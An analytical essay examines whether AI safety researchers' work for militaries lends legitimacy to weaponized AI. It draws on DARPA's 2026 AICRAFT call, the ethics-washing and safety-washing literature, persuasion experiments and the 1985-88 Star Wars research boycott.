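# Does Working with Militaries Lend Legitimacy to Weaponized AI? The Ethics-Washing Argument Against Safety Researchers' Involvement

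## The argument, its terms and a dispute that shows it

AI safety researchers study how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Many work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers intend. Armed forces also want reliable AI, and some now pay safety researchers to help. Critics object that a respected researcher who takes such work legitimizes the military programme, meaning that the researcher makes it seem acceptable or rightful to some audience, whether or not it is.

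The worry is greatest for autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without human intervention. States have discussed them since the mid-2010s under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. Some of those states, the coalition Stop Killer Robots and others are campaigning for a binding treaty to ban or limit them.

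### The AICRAFT call

In March 2026 AE Studio, a company that does alignment research and hires out engineering teams, posted a call for applicants to a project called AICRAFT on an online forum that many alignment researchers read. The project was funded by DARPA, the research agency of the US defense department (the Pentagon, which the US government has also called the Department of War since September 2025). AE Studio would choose six researchers with risky ideas that might otherwise go untested. Each would get a professional engineering team for a two-week pilot and a $1,000 stipend for about four hours of their own time. The most promising pilots might run for another three months.

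AE Studio presented this as DARPA's first direct engagement with the alignment community, and hoped that success would bring in government money on a scale that private donors cannot match. It reasoned that a military cannot field a system that pursues hidden objectives or behaves unpredictably in new conditions, so the Pentagon has to care about alignment, even if it uses a different term. The company makes a similar pitch in *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*.

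Mordechai Rorvig, a science journalist and former staff writer at Quanta Magazine, objected in a comment under the post. Rorvig compared its call to a petrochemical company visiting an environmental conference to recruit people for "environmentally friendly" ways of extracting petroleum. The company could no doubt use the attendees' expertise, but the comparison raises the question of whether the conference is meant to supply it. Rorvig also argued that militaries are about the worst actors when it comes to misuse, that aligning an AI to a military does not make it moral, and that the call ignored what the United States was then doing in Iran and Venezuela.

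AE Studio replied that the Pentagon will build AI whether or not alignment researchers take part, and that refusing would therefore spare researchers moral blame but make the systems worse. Defenders of the call added that the money fell under budget category 6.1, which covers fundamental science, rather than the categories that fund applications.

The two sides were arguing about different effects. AE Studio's answer concerns the quality of the systems the Pentagon ends up with, while Rorvig's comparison with an oil company concerns what it means for a defence agency to recruit openly among people known for worrying about AI. AE Studio did not address that point, but Rorvig did not spell it out either. The comparison suggests the point but leaves out several steps of the argument.

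### The premises

Written out in full, the legitimization argument looks like this:

1. Respected safety researchers have a reputation for caution about AI, and outsiders can see when one of them works with a military.
2. Because of what they see, some audience finds the military's AI programme more credible and more acceptable than it otherwise would.
3. As such work accumulates, people stop treating weaponized AI as contested and come to treat it as ordinary.
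4. Governments then become less likely to agree on binding limits for autonomous weapons, or they agree on weaker ones.
5. This loss outweighs the good that the researchers do by taking part.
6. Respected safety researchers should therefore abstain, alone or as part of an organised pledge.

Premises 2, 3 and 4 are causal claims about credibility, normalization and prohibition. Each could be true while the others are false. A famous researcher's involvement might briefly reassure a congressional committee without changing the wider culture. Weaponized AI might become ordinary and a treaty might still restrict it, as treaties have limited other weapons that armies considered ordinary.

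The credibility claim depends on implied endorsement, which occurs when an audience takes a person's participation as approval even though the person has stated none. An experiment could test this by describing the same programme to two groups, naming a respected safety researcher to only one of them, and comparing how acceptable each group finds it. Other evidence would include officials citing the researchers' names when someone challenges the programme, or internal papers showing that officials recruited them for reputation as well as skill. People who learn of the work may instead think less of the researcher and no better of the programme, in which case the claim is false for that audience. Voters, legislators, diplomats and young engineers choosing a job may react differently.

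Showing normalization takes evidence over time, and a change in attitudes does not by itself prove what caused it. Examples of change are easy to find. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026), in *The implicated scientist*, describe technology companies that until recently kept their military work as confidential as possible and now announce it. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) warns against these weapons but concedes that the time to discuss full bans "seems increasingly in the past". It says this is because the major military powers had already committed themselves to such weapons, a reason unrelated to researchers' involvement with militaries. For the normalization claim to be true, attitudes would have to shift after visible engagement, and shift further where there was more of it, by more than wars, great-power rivalry and rising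 budgets can explain.

Evidence on whether researchers' involvement hinders prohibition should be sought in the negotiating record. The evidence would be strong if a government had leaned towards a treaty and then turned away, citing safeguards that researchers had built or principles they had helped to write. Campaigners' loss of expert witnesses to defence work would also count if their case suffered for it. A state that opposed binding rules all along and quotes a scientist in its support proves little, since it would have blocked the treaty anyway.

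### From ethics-washing to safety-washing

Much of the argument's vocabulary comes from disputes about technology companies. Ethics-washing means using ethical language, principles or advisers to look responsible while avoiding changes in conduct or binding rules. The term is modelled on greenwashing, an older word for misleading environmental claims. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credited it to a talk that Chris Marsden gave at a Cambridge conference in May 2018. Wagner complained that policymakers who could not or would not regulate had begun to treat ethics as an easier alternative. One of his examples is a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team who repeatedly told a conference panel how ethically the company acted, and blamed the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis.

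Wagner did not think all such work hollow. He proposed six minimum conditions for taking an ethics initiative seriously:

- early and regular participation by outsiders with a stake in the matter;
- independent external oversight;
- openness about how and why decisions came about;
- a stable list of standards, with reasons for choosing those and not others;
- no substitution of ethics for fundamental or human rights;
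- a clear statement of what happens when the commitments conflict with the law.

The list would serve for a defence programme almost unchanged, although secrecy makes the conditions on openness and outside participation hard to meet.

A year later the philosopher Thomas Metzinger gave the word a more pointed meaning, based on his experience in the European Commission's 52-member expert group on AI, whose guidelines appeared in April 2019. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, reports that the group had asked Metzinger and a colleague from the retailer Zalando to draw up red lines, uses of AI that Europe should rule out. These included research on autonomous weapons. Industry representatives, who together with their lobby associations held half the seats, pressed for the term "red lines" to be removed, and neither it nor "non-negotiable" appeared in the final text. Metzinger used "ethics washing"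 to describe companies taking part in an ethical debate in order to postpone or prevent legislation. In an op-ed excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he described ethics debates as "elegant public decorations" for an investment strategy. He also called the guidelines, which he had helped write, the best in the world on the subject. The case supports the critics on one point, that a serious ethicist's presence did not save the prohibition he wanted. It doesn't show whether the guidelines would have been better or worse if he had stayed away.

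The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019) applied the word to the Pentagon in the same year. Rodrigo Ochigame, who wrote it, had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in the AI ethics group of Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab. Ochigame sorted the possible responses to a controversial technology into three: voluntary principles with no legal regulation, moderate rules that require technical adjustments, and restrictive law that curbs or bans the technology. Industry tends to support the first two and oppose the third, and Ochigame wrote that MIT "lent credibility" to the idea that companies could police themselves. The essay quotes a colleague's internal email about the Partnership on AI, which large technology firms had founded. The colleague wrote that the association of MIT and the American Civil Liberties Union with the Partnership "practically ends up serving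 a legitimating function", since neither had any power there.

Ochigame then turned to the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory body under the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, which published recommended AI ethics principles in November 2019 after input from MIT and others. The board avoided the word "fairness", reasoning that fights should not be fair. Ochigame objected most that such a framework leaves no room to ask whether some things, such as drones for targeted killing, should be prohibited. The same three options recur in the debate on autonomous weapons. Responsible military AI, the policy approach that accepts military AI and governs it by voluntary principles and good practice, is at the mild end, and the prohibition campaign is at the other. The essay is good evidence of what insiders said to one another, but its only evidence that any legislator, officer or voter thought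 better of the Pentagon because of MIT is the participants' own belief.

Philosophers soon pushed back against the loose use of the term. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepted that companies were using ethics as a façade, but warned that critics had started to treat moral philosophy itself as a communications strategy. She sees it as a form of inquiry that people need in order to judge between policies, including a ban. Her warning also applies to military work, since an ethicist on a defence advisory board may be there for show or may be changing what the board recommends, and no one can tell which from the invitation alone.

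In *When There's no Fun in Funding*, Herzog, Hoijtink and colleagues suggest identifying ethics-washing by its results, with the researcher's conclusions making no significant difference to whether anyone adopts the technology. They tell a story, which they say is based on a real case, about an assistant professor of law who refused to advise a surveillance project because it conflicted with legal norms. She later found that the applicants had listed her as their ethics adviser anyway, apparently because they wanted her name. The project won its grant and went ahead.

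Safety-washing is the same practice with safety research, used to make a system or programme look safer than it is. Critics first aimed the charge at AI companies. Vaintrob (2023), in *Beware safety washing*, listed tactics such as choosing a convenient definition of safety, or setting up a safety team, featuring it in the media and giving it little power. Vaintrob argued that safety-washing falsely reassures people, leads some to work for harmful projects by mistake, and gives a company that already enjoys the credit less reason to earn it. A commenter raised a problem that remains. Outsiders can measure a firm's carbon emissions, but nobody agrees on the right approach to AI safety, so people can use the term to attack anyone with a different research agenda. Vaintrob conceded the point. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, later applied the term to the field's own benchmarks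 and asked whether they measure progress in safety at all. In the defence setting, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) uses a related phrase, "safety revisionism", for definitions of safety that depart from established military standards.

Legitimization is broader than either kind of washing, which makes a programme look better without improving it. Sound safety work that makes a weapon more reliable may also make it more acceptable, without anyone being deceived. Critics who want a ban have reason to fear this case more, because there is no sham for them to expose.

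### Harm, corruption and guilt

People often confuse the legitimization argument with three other objections. A simple way to separate them is to imagine that the researcher's work stays secret forever.

The objection that the work itself does harm applies equally to secret work. A technique that makes a targeting system more dependable leads to the same deaths whoever knows about it. Rorvig's remark about misuse is an objection of this kind. The legitimization argument, by contrast, could succeed even against research that turned out to be useless, if enough people heard who was doing it.

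Another objection is that military money corrupts those who take it. Current Affairs' *"AI Ethics" Discourse Ignores Its Deadliest Use* partly attributes the field's near-silence on weapons to Pentagon funding, and notes that Carnegie Mellon University alone has more than 20 contracts with the department. Conferences ask researchers to state the potential harms of their work, and the author doubts that anyone would list killing when a military is paying. This is plausible, but the article infers it from the funding without comparing funded and unfunded researchers. It also blames the worldview of Silicon Valley, which would produce the same silence without a grant. Herzog and colleagues likewise distinguish funders' steering of research from ethics-washing. Legitimization depends on how an audience sees the researcher's involvement, so a researcher whom the money does not corrupt can still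 lend legitimacy, and may lend the most.

Someone may also object on grounds of guilt, holding that anyone who helps build weapons shares responsibility for the deaths, even if the work stays hidden and makes no difference to the outcome. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia take a more careful position. They borrow Michael Rothberg's term "implicated subject" for someone who contributes to or benefits from an unjust system without controlling it. They expressly distinguish implication from blame and say it calls for reflection and collective action to change the system. They also make a causal claim of the kind in premise 3, that military funding of academic research brings universities and armed forces closer and normalises the relationship. A reader can accept either the moral claim or the causal one and doubt the other.

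When safety researchers' involvement is secret, it lends almost no legitimacy, because only people inside the programme know about it. Even there, a colleague known for caution may still reassure a doubtful officer or engineer.

### What outsiders can see

The kind of engagement therefore matters. Engagement covers any visible work a researcher does for or with a military, whether research, testing, advice, employment or paid projects. Some kinds are much more visible than others.

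Classified employment is the least visible form of involvement. Outsiders may know who a researcher works for but not what the work is, so they have little beyond the job itself to interpret as approval. The strongest objections to this kind of work concern harm and consent. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) recommends that institutions protect students and junior researchers from drifting into classified work without clearly opting in.

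Advice can be nearly invisible or very public. The Intercept's *AI giants work hand in hand with the Pentagon, contracts reveal* reported agreements under which AI companies were to give the Pentagon "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they would predict the dangers their own future products might pose. Until the contracts became public, such advice could reassure only the officials who received it. By contrast, WBUR's *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails* (2026) publicly links an adviser to a document by introducing Heather Roff to radio listeners as the researcher who wrote the Pentagon's AI ethical principles in 2019.

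Testing falls somewhere in between. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (December 2025) announced a $3.7 million DARPA contract to develop a method for evaluating AI and run tests with it. The company says the programme should show when people can rely on a system and when they should be cautious. A tester may find that a system performs badly, which would reduce its credibility if the result were published. Otherwise, the public may learn only that experts examined the system, not what they found.

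Open research is the most visible form of involvement. The DAF AI Accelerator, which the US Department of the Air Force runs with MIT, lists a project on explainable AI and "Transparent Value Alignment" on the same page as one on AI models for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. DARPA (2026) describes AI Forge, a forum it set up with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body for AI testing and standards. The forum connects universities and leading AI companies with defence and security officials, and gives academics access to large-scale computing. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post to the alignment community, recommends the forum as a way to get alignment research into "government and military applications".

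Basic research grants are usually open too, since authors name their funders in print, but people dispute how far the grants are from weapons work. Defenders of AICRAFT cited the 6.1 label. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia cite an analysis of Pentagon grant solicitations from 2007 to 2023, in which Widder and colleagues concluded that the category of basic research gives scientists moral cover while still enlisting them in a military agenda. The criteria in some solicitations included building long-term relationships between university researchers and the department, or training students for the defence workforce.

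So the work closest to weapons tends to be the least visible. The engineer doing classified work may contribute a great deal to a weapon and almost nothing to its reputation, while an academic who spends four hours on an AICRAFT pilot contributes little to any weapon but is publicly associated with DARPA. If the legitimization argument is right, it applies most strongly to public work like the academic's, which looks the most harmless.

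## How a respected name lends credibility to a weapons programme

An academic who joins an AICRAFT pilot has not endorsed any weapon. If outsiders think better of the Pentagon's AI work afterwards, they have inferred something from the mere fact that the academic joined.

Suppose a legislator must vote on money for a military AI programme. She cannot inspect the software, much of the test data is secret, and she would struggle to interpret it anyway. But she learns that a researcher she knows has warned about unreliable AI for years has joined the programme. If she thinks, perhaps without noticing, that he would be unlikely to join a bad programme, she concludes that this one is probably good.

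This reasoning is sensible if the researcher could tell a good programme from a bad one and would have turned down the bad one. Often he could not tell, because participants in AICRAFT see little beyond the pilots they proposed. Their joining shows that they liked the terms, but it is almost no evidence about the targeting software that another part of the Pentagon is buying. An outsider may not distinguish AICRAFT from that purchase.

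### Who is watching

Legislators can fund a programme and question it less closely than they otherwise would. Officials have sometimes courted legislators openly. James Ionson, who ran the science office of the 1980s missile-defence programme known as Star Wars, said that being able to name university researchers would help sell it to Congress.

Voters can choose to tolerate a weapons programme. Few of them could name an AI safety researcher, so they depend on how a journalist or press officer introduces the person, as WBUR did with Heather Roff. Young engineers can choose to work on the programme, and they are more likely to recognise the researcher's name. Many of them will care less about whether the programme is sound than about whether colleagues will think worse of them for working on it.

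Military lawyers can clear a weapon or a procedure for use, and a lawyer may need to show only that a qualified person took part. In that case, the expert's presence matters more than the expert's opinion. Other states can accept a government's assurances about its weapons instead of pressing for a treaty, but they are probably the hardest audience to convince, because they have their own experts and good reason to doubt anyone the Pentagon pays.

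### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much the legislator should infer. Say she gives the programme a 0.40 chance of being sound. Let *p* be the probability that a given researcher would join a sound programme and *q* the probability that he would join an unsound one. Once she learns that he has joined, her estimate should become

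0.40 × *p* ÷ (0.40 × *p* + 0.60 × *q*).

In a hypothetical case, an observer initially puts the probability that a weapons programme is sound at 0.4. An enthusiast for military AI joins sound programmes with probability 0.9 and unsound ones with probability 0.8. If he joins, her estimate rises only slightly, to 0.36 ÷ 0.84, or about 0.43. A known sceptic joins sound programmes with probability 0.5 and unsound ones with probability 0.1. If he joins, her estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.20 ÷ 0.26, or about 0.77. If he refuses, it falls to about 0.27.

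| Researcher | Joins if sound | Joins if unsound | Estimate if he joins | Estimate if he refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Selective sceptic | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| Sceptic who joins either kind to reduce harm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Sceptic who seeks out the worst programmes | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.54 |

A programme therefore gains far more credibility from a critic's involvement than from an admirer's. If the critic really is selective and well informed, the programme deserves the extra credibility, and the legislator is right to move to 0.77. A critic this selective would refuse about three times in four, and the legislator would lower her estimate after each refusal, so her estimates over many programmes would still average 0.40.

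Other researchers join for a different reason. Many would say that they take part to make a dangerous programme less dangerous, and would do so whether or not it was sound. A legislator who knows this should keep her estimate at 0.40 when they join. If she mistakes such a researcher for a selective sceptic, she raises her estimate to 0.77 without evidence. Even if she thinks it equally likely that he is selective or that he is reducing harm, she raises it to about 0.53. If a researcher deliberately goes where the danger is greatest, his joining should lower her estimate, much as a visit from a bomb disposal team should make people more worried about a building.

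So engagement meant to reduce harm makes a programme look sounder than it is only when the audience misreads the motive. AE Studio openly said, in a reply beneath the call for applicants, that its motive was to reduce harm. Anyone who read and believed that reply had no reason to think better of the Pentagon's other programmes. But a congressional aide who later sees a list of names in a budget request will not have read the reply, and could misread the motive.

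One complication is that the researcher may actually improve the programme. Suppose his work would make one in five unsound programmes sound. Even if the legislator fully understands his motive, she should then raise her estimate that the programme is sound from 0.40 to 0.52, and the programme will again have earned the added credibility.

The other complication favours the critics. The calculation concerns whether a programme is sound, but people can find a programme more acceptable without thinking it sounder. Even if a famous researcher explains that they joined to limit harm, a student who understands this may still conclude that military work no longer ruins anyone's reputation.

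### Experiments with unexpected endorsers

Political scientists have tested whether people give more weight to an endorser who would normally be on the other side. The theorist Calvert had argued that a biased adviser's advice is especially informative when it goes against the adviser's bias. *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (Berinsky, 2015) applied this idea to a false rumour that Barack Obama's health care law would set up "death panels" to decide who received care.

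In May 2010, two months after the law passed, some members of an internet panel read a news story quoting opponents who spread the rumour. Others read the same story with a correction from two non-partisan organisations. Berinsky added a further rebuttal for two more groups, either from a Democratic congressman or from a Republican senator, whose party stood to gain from the rumour. A control group read nothing. Berinsky then asked everyone whether the law required elderly patients to discuss "end of life" options, including euthanasia, with officials.

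Among all 1,596 respondents, 58% of those who read the Republican's rebuttal rejected the claim, compared with 54% for the Democrat's and 50% in the control group. Among the 876 who had passed two attention checks, the figures were 69%, 60% and 57%. The Republican's nine-point advantage over the Democrat could be due to chance (p = 0.147). When Berinsky questioned attentive respondents again about a week later, rejection in the Republican group had dropped from 68% to 58%, one point above the control group. The Republican senator's rebuttal did not increase support for the law either, which was 48% among attentive respondents who read it and 51% among those who had read nothing.

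*Shot by the Messenger* (Baum and Groeling, 2008) found larger effects in a study of national security. In its experiment, 1,610 students were shown edited news reports on domestic spying and the Iraq war in which members of Congress praised or criticised President George W. Bush. The students then said whether they approved of his handling of national security. Among those who identified with neither main party, disapproval was about 14 percentage points lower after praise from Democrats than after criticism from Bush's fellow Republicans. The difference between the predictable messages, praise from Republicans and criticism from Democrats, was small and not significant. Howell and Kriner (2007) reached a similar conclusion about the Iraq war from more than 5,000 congressional speeches and three survey experiments, finding that appeals worked best when people trusted the source or when the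 source clearly had something to lose by making them.

The 14 points are the difference between the effects of an unexpected attack and an unexpected compliment. There was no neutral group, so a compliment alone presumably has a smaller effect. The students were also rating a president, which is not the same as supporting a war. Baum and Groeling found so little real Democratic praise of Bush that they attributed a Republican senator's words to a Democrat. This scarcity fits the worked example well, since rarity is part of what makes an opponent's endorsement valuable.

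All these endorsers were politicians, and the audience knew their loyalties from a party label. *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* (Guisinger and Saunders, 2016) reports nine experiments with unaffiliated experts. The experts could move opinion a long way when most people did not already share their view and the parties had not split. Agreement that the United States should make more use of the World Trade Organization's dispute system rose by 16 points among Democrats and 23 among Republicans. An unaffiliated expert had no significant effect on opinion about carbon trading or air strikes against Iran, two issues on which the parties were far apart.

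Syria was the exception. The parties agreed with each other but not with the experts, yet an expert message in favour of intervention raised support by only nine points among Democrats and one among Republicans. Guisinger and Saunders repeated the experiment during the chemical weapons crisis of August 2013 and found effects close to zero. They suspect people were tired of war. In all nine experiments the expert message also contained reasons, so it is unclear how much of any change came from the endorsement itself.

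An obscure programme for testing battlefield AI is like the trade question, because few people have a view on it and a trusted expert could give them one. Autonomous drones for an unpopular war seem closer to the Syria case.

Scientists may also be poor messengers on security. Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019), in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, gave 1,850 online respondents a message about climate change as a threat either to the environment or to national security, and varied its stated author. When the security message was attributed to climate scientists, people were less willing to support laws promoting renewable energy, and less sure that climate change was happening, than when it had no named source. An alignment researcher has the expertise to vouch for a system's reliability but not for the military need for it, so vouching for the need might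 not help the programme.

The researcher may also lose credibility. PsyPost describes an experiment in which a climate scientist could call for action on climate change without losing credibility, except when endorsing the construction of more nuclear power plants. Working on weapons is at least as controversial as endorsing nuclear power.

Most of these participants were ordinary citizens or students, while the legitimization argument is often about legislators, who may not respond very differently. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) cites a meta-analysis by Kertzer of 162 experiments run on both elites and the public. The two groups moved in different directions in fewer than 2% of cases and by different amounts in a little over 10%. But the gaps have been larger on nuclear weapons, which may be the closest comparison.

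No known experiment varies whether a scientist or an ethicist endorses a military technology, though one may well exist. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) and the work reviewed in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) study opinion on military AI by varying other things, including how a weapon is framed, how often it might hit the wrong target, who the enemy is and how much control a human keeps. A direct test would compare opinions of a programme with and without a known sceptic's name, and would need a third group that also learns he joined to reduce harm. If this group thought no better of the programme than the group not shown his name, explaining his motive would have stopped his name from adding credibility.

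Until someone runs the study, the best guess is that a sceptic's involvement has a modest effect on people who notice it and have no firm view. The effect probably fades soon unless somebody, such as a programme's press office, keeps mentioning the name.

### Disclaimers, criticism and conditions

Even if a researcher says publicly that taking part in a weapons programme is not approval, an old finding in psychology suggests that many people will infer approval anyway. Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, had 51 students read a short essay for or against Fidel Castro's Cuba and estimate the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (hostile) to 70 (favourable). When the writer had chosen the side, the estimates averaged about 60 for the favourable essay and 17 for the hostile one. When an instructor had assigned the side, they averaged 44 and 23. The gap halved, but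 it should have nearly disappeared, because an assigned essay reveals very little about its writer's attitude. Psychologists have since reproduced the basic effect with thousands of participants.

If people discount an outright order only by half, they will probably discount a volunteer's explanation even less. Jones and Harris's result concerns implied endorsement, and they did not test whether people then think better of the programme.

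Disclaimers also have to reach people and be remembered. The law professor had given the clearest disclaimer possible by refusing to advise a surveillance project, but the applicants listed the professor anyway. Berinsky found that corrections lost force within a week, while the views of people who had read only the rumour did not change, and that repeating a rumour made it stronger. Any disclaimer must mention the link between the researcher and the military, and some readers may remember only the link.

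Publishing criticism should work better, since it gives the audience information about the programme. Even so, people may read the critic's participation as partial approval. In a second experiment by Jones and Harris, some speakers were told to defend Castro in a debate but gave a balanced speech instead. Students rated their attitude at 33 on the same scale, about halfway between the 41 for speakers who defended Castro as ordered and the 24 for those who attacked him on orders. Only seven students rated the balanced speech.

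When a tester is free to criticise a programme, her silence is evidence that it is sound. Suppose she would publish criticism of 60% of unsound programmes and of no sound ones. Even if her joining is not evidence either way, her silence should raise the legislator's estimate that the programme is sound from 0.40 to about 0.63. That increase is justified only if she is free to speak. If her contract lets the agency block publication and the legislator does not know it, the programme gets the same credit even though her silence is not evidence of soundness. Critics of military engagement therefore have reason to ask about publication rights before motives.

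Setting conditions on taking part strengthens the endorsement that a disclaimer is meant to weaken. If a researcher announces that he will join only programmes that keep a human in charge of every attack, he can't also insist that his joining means nothing, because being more selective makes his joining more informative. If the chance that he joins an unsound programme falls from 0.1 to 0.02, his joining raises the legislator's estimate that the programme is sound to about 0.94.

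When a researcher sets conditions for joining a military programme, the programme deserves the credibility he lends it if somebody enforces the conditions and he leaves publicly when the military breaks them. If nobody enforces them, he has lent it more credibility than he would have by joining without conditions. The independent oversight and openness about decisions that Wagner demands would let outsiders check whether the conditions are met. A narrower condition might help a researcher who joins to reduce harm more. The agency could agree not to use his name in budget requests or publicity without giving his reason for taking part. The people most likely to misread him would then see his explanation, though journalists could still leave it out.

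### When the military lends the legitimacy

The armed forces can also lend credibility to the researchers. Some people who worry about advanced AI think proposals to slow or control it fail because officials do not take the danger seriously, and that officials would do so if the military were concerned. *Institutional Cue-Giving and Persuasion*, an experiment with 1,500 Americans, applies a similar idea to climate policy. People trust some parts of government much more than others, so a respected military might persuade people whom party politicians cannot.

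The worked example suggests when this should succeed. Armed forces want capable AI, so a general who warns that his own side's systems may pursue hidden objectives is speaking against an obvious interest. Warning about Chinese AI doesn't go against that interest and may help his budget. DARPA's funding of alignment work falls somewhere in between. It shows that the agency considers the problem worth some money, but a defence agency would also fund alignment just to get better weapons.

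The climate experiment by Bolsen and colleagues gives the best available hint of what military backing achieves. Naming military leaders as the source made people more likely to see climate change as a threat to national security, whichever of the two messages they read. But attributing the security message to these leaders did not change support for laws promoting renewable energy or belief that climate change was happening.

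If AI follows the same pattern, military backing would persuade people that misaligned AI is a security problem without making them want to restrict AI. They might well conclude that the armed forces need more reliable AI and more money to build it. That could help alignment researchers who are short of funds. It would do little for the campaign to prohibit autonomous weapons, which objects to them even when they reliably do what their operators intend.

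The exchange also depends on who hears about it. AE Studio announced DARPA's interest on a forum whose readers already took misaligned AI seriously. Most of the officers and legislators who might have learned something from the announcement don't read that forum.

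## The boycott of Star Wars research, 1985 to 1988

Nobody seems to have tested experimentally how a scientist's name affects a weapons programme, but in 1985 thousands of American academics had to decide whether to lend their names to one. They debated the decision in print, including the value of their names to the programme.

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) or Star Wars, covered lasers, particle beams and other ways of destroying missiles in flight. The Pentagon proposed to spend $26 billion on it over five years. Opponents doubted it would ever work, and feared that trying to build it would speed up the arms race and wreck the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union had limited such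 defences.

In 1984 the SDI organisation opened an Office of Innovative Science and Technology to bring in universities and small businesses. According to Physics Today's *Ionson and Mense Leave SDIO*, the idea for the office is generally credited to James Ionson, a NASA astrophysicist who became its head. Ionson had told the programme's director, Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, that it needed a unit for hard problems that its other parts wouldn't take on. The office received 3% of the SDI budget. By fiscal 1988 that came to $108 million, which paid for about 550 contracts, roughly half of them in universities.

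Much of the work seemed to have little to do with missiles. *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus*, by Charles, gives the example of J. R. Shealy, an electrical engineer at Cornell who saw SDI as a way to pay for research on growing semiconductor crystals. But the SDI office's university grants all came from budget category 6.3, advanced development, as Robert Krinsky pointed out in *Science and the Military*, a special issue of the antiwar magazine Science for the People. AICRAFT's defenders can at least cite category 6.1, which covers basic research.

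### "Prestige and credibility"

In March 1985 Ionson briefed 240 academics from 124 institutions and handed out a list of research topics. According to Paul Gray, the president of MIT, Ionson told researchers at a meeting that month that academic participation would add "prestige and credibility" to SDI and "influence the Congress to be more generous in funding the program". Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists* reported Gray's account in July 1985. Gray called the recruiting a "manipulative effort to garner implicit institutional endorsement" and accused its organisers of using universities as political instruments to cut short a public debate. He said of MIT, "This university will not be so used."

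Gray did not stop anyone at MIT from taking SDI money. Five days earlier, the provost, Francis Low, had explained the university's policy in the student newspaper. According to Physics Today, Low argued that academic freedom lets professors take public positions and also lets them choose their research, provided the sponsor does not restrict publication or access and the project suits a university. By that reasoning, accepting SDI grants implied no institutional position.

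Low was answering a letter that had suggested another way university grants could sway Congress. The letter said that missile and aircraft workers had swung many votes on weapons, and that the Pentagon wanted researchers to become a similar constituency. A professor who lobbies for a grant helps the programme even if nobody thinks better of it as a result. Ionson's reported hope for a more generous Congress fits either explanation, but the phrase "prestige and credibility" fits only legitimization.

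Cornell tried to keep its researchers' SDI work from being taken as the university's endorsement. Anyone there who applied for SDI money had to include a written statement that the university did not permit classified research and that sponsors could not use Cornell's name in publicity or promotion. A similar condition might help a researcher who joins a programme to reduce harm. But Cornell's restriction applied only to sponsors, so a senator or journalist who knew where the money went could still use the university's name.

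David Mermin, a physicist at Cornell, thought such precautions were useless. He said that "no set of disclaimers can neutralize the implicit scientific endorsement" that every application would convey to Congress. Jones and Harris's experiment, in which students only half discounted an essay written on orders, gives some reason to agree with him about disclaimers. His claim about every application sounds less plausible, because members of Congress do not read them, but Ionson's office did use them in bulk. In 1985 it distributed a briefing document that called the response of academics, businesses and government laboratories "immediate and overwhelming". Even scientists who had only asked how to apply were counted in that response, and so became evidence of scientific support for the programme.

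### The pledge

That boast helped provoke a boycott. In the summer of 1985, physicists John Kogut and Michael Weissman of the University of Illinois, and graduate student Lisbeth Gronlund and postdoc David Wright of Cornell, circulated petitions whose signers promised not to seek or accept SDI funds. The organisers later merged the petitions into one national pledge.

An early Cornell version of the pledge said that the programme's "political acceptance" depended on individual scientists taking part. The later text, which the American Physical Society has reprinted, contains nearly all of the legitimization argument. It said that anyone who took part would lend a university's good name to doubtful science and "give legitimacy to this program" just when its backers wanted prestigious institutions involved to help win over Congress. The signers hoped their refusal would persuade the public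 and Congress to withdraw support.

Some researchers refused the money without mentioning legitimacy. Eight people in Berkeley's computer science division, including Richard Karp and Manuel Blum, signed the *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*. They refused because they thought a reliable defence was technically infeasible and a partial one would make nuclear war more likely.

The pledge spread quickly. By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. A September 1986 item reprinted in Optics & Photonics News' *30, 20 and 10 Years Ago in OPN* reported that 57% of professors in the top 20 physics departments had signed. Steve Nadis, in the same issue of Science for the People as Krinsky, reported more than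 12,000 signers worldwide by early 1988, including over 3,000 in Japan.

Engineers were more divided than physicists. At Illinois, 53 of the 73 physicists had signed the petition by the end of September 1985, but it had made less headway among the engineers. At Cornell, the head of electrical engineering told Physics Today that between a fifth and a quarter of the faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts.

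Scientists in government and industrial laboratories could hardly join the boycott, because they rarely controlled where their funding came from and might have lost their jobs for refusing it. Some of them instead wrote a letter asking Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research. More than 2,100 people from over 130 laboratories eventually signed it.

A petition attracts people who already agree with it, so the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, paid a polling firm to interview 549 physicists picked at random from the American Physical Society's directory. They considered SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29%. But they favoured basic laboratory research on it, the kind of work that the pledge asked them to refuse, by 77% to 21%.

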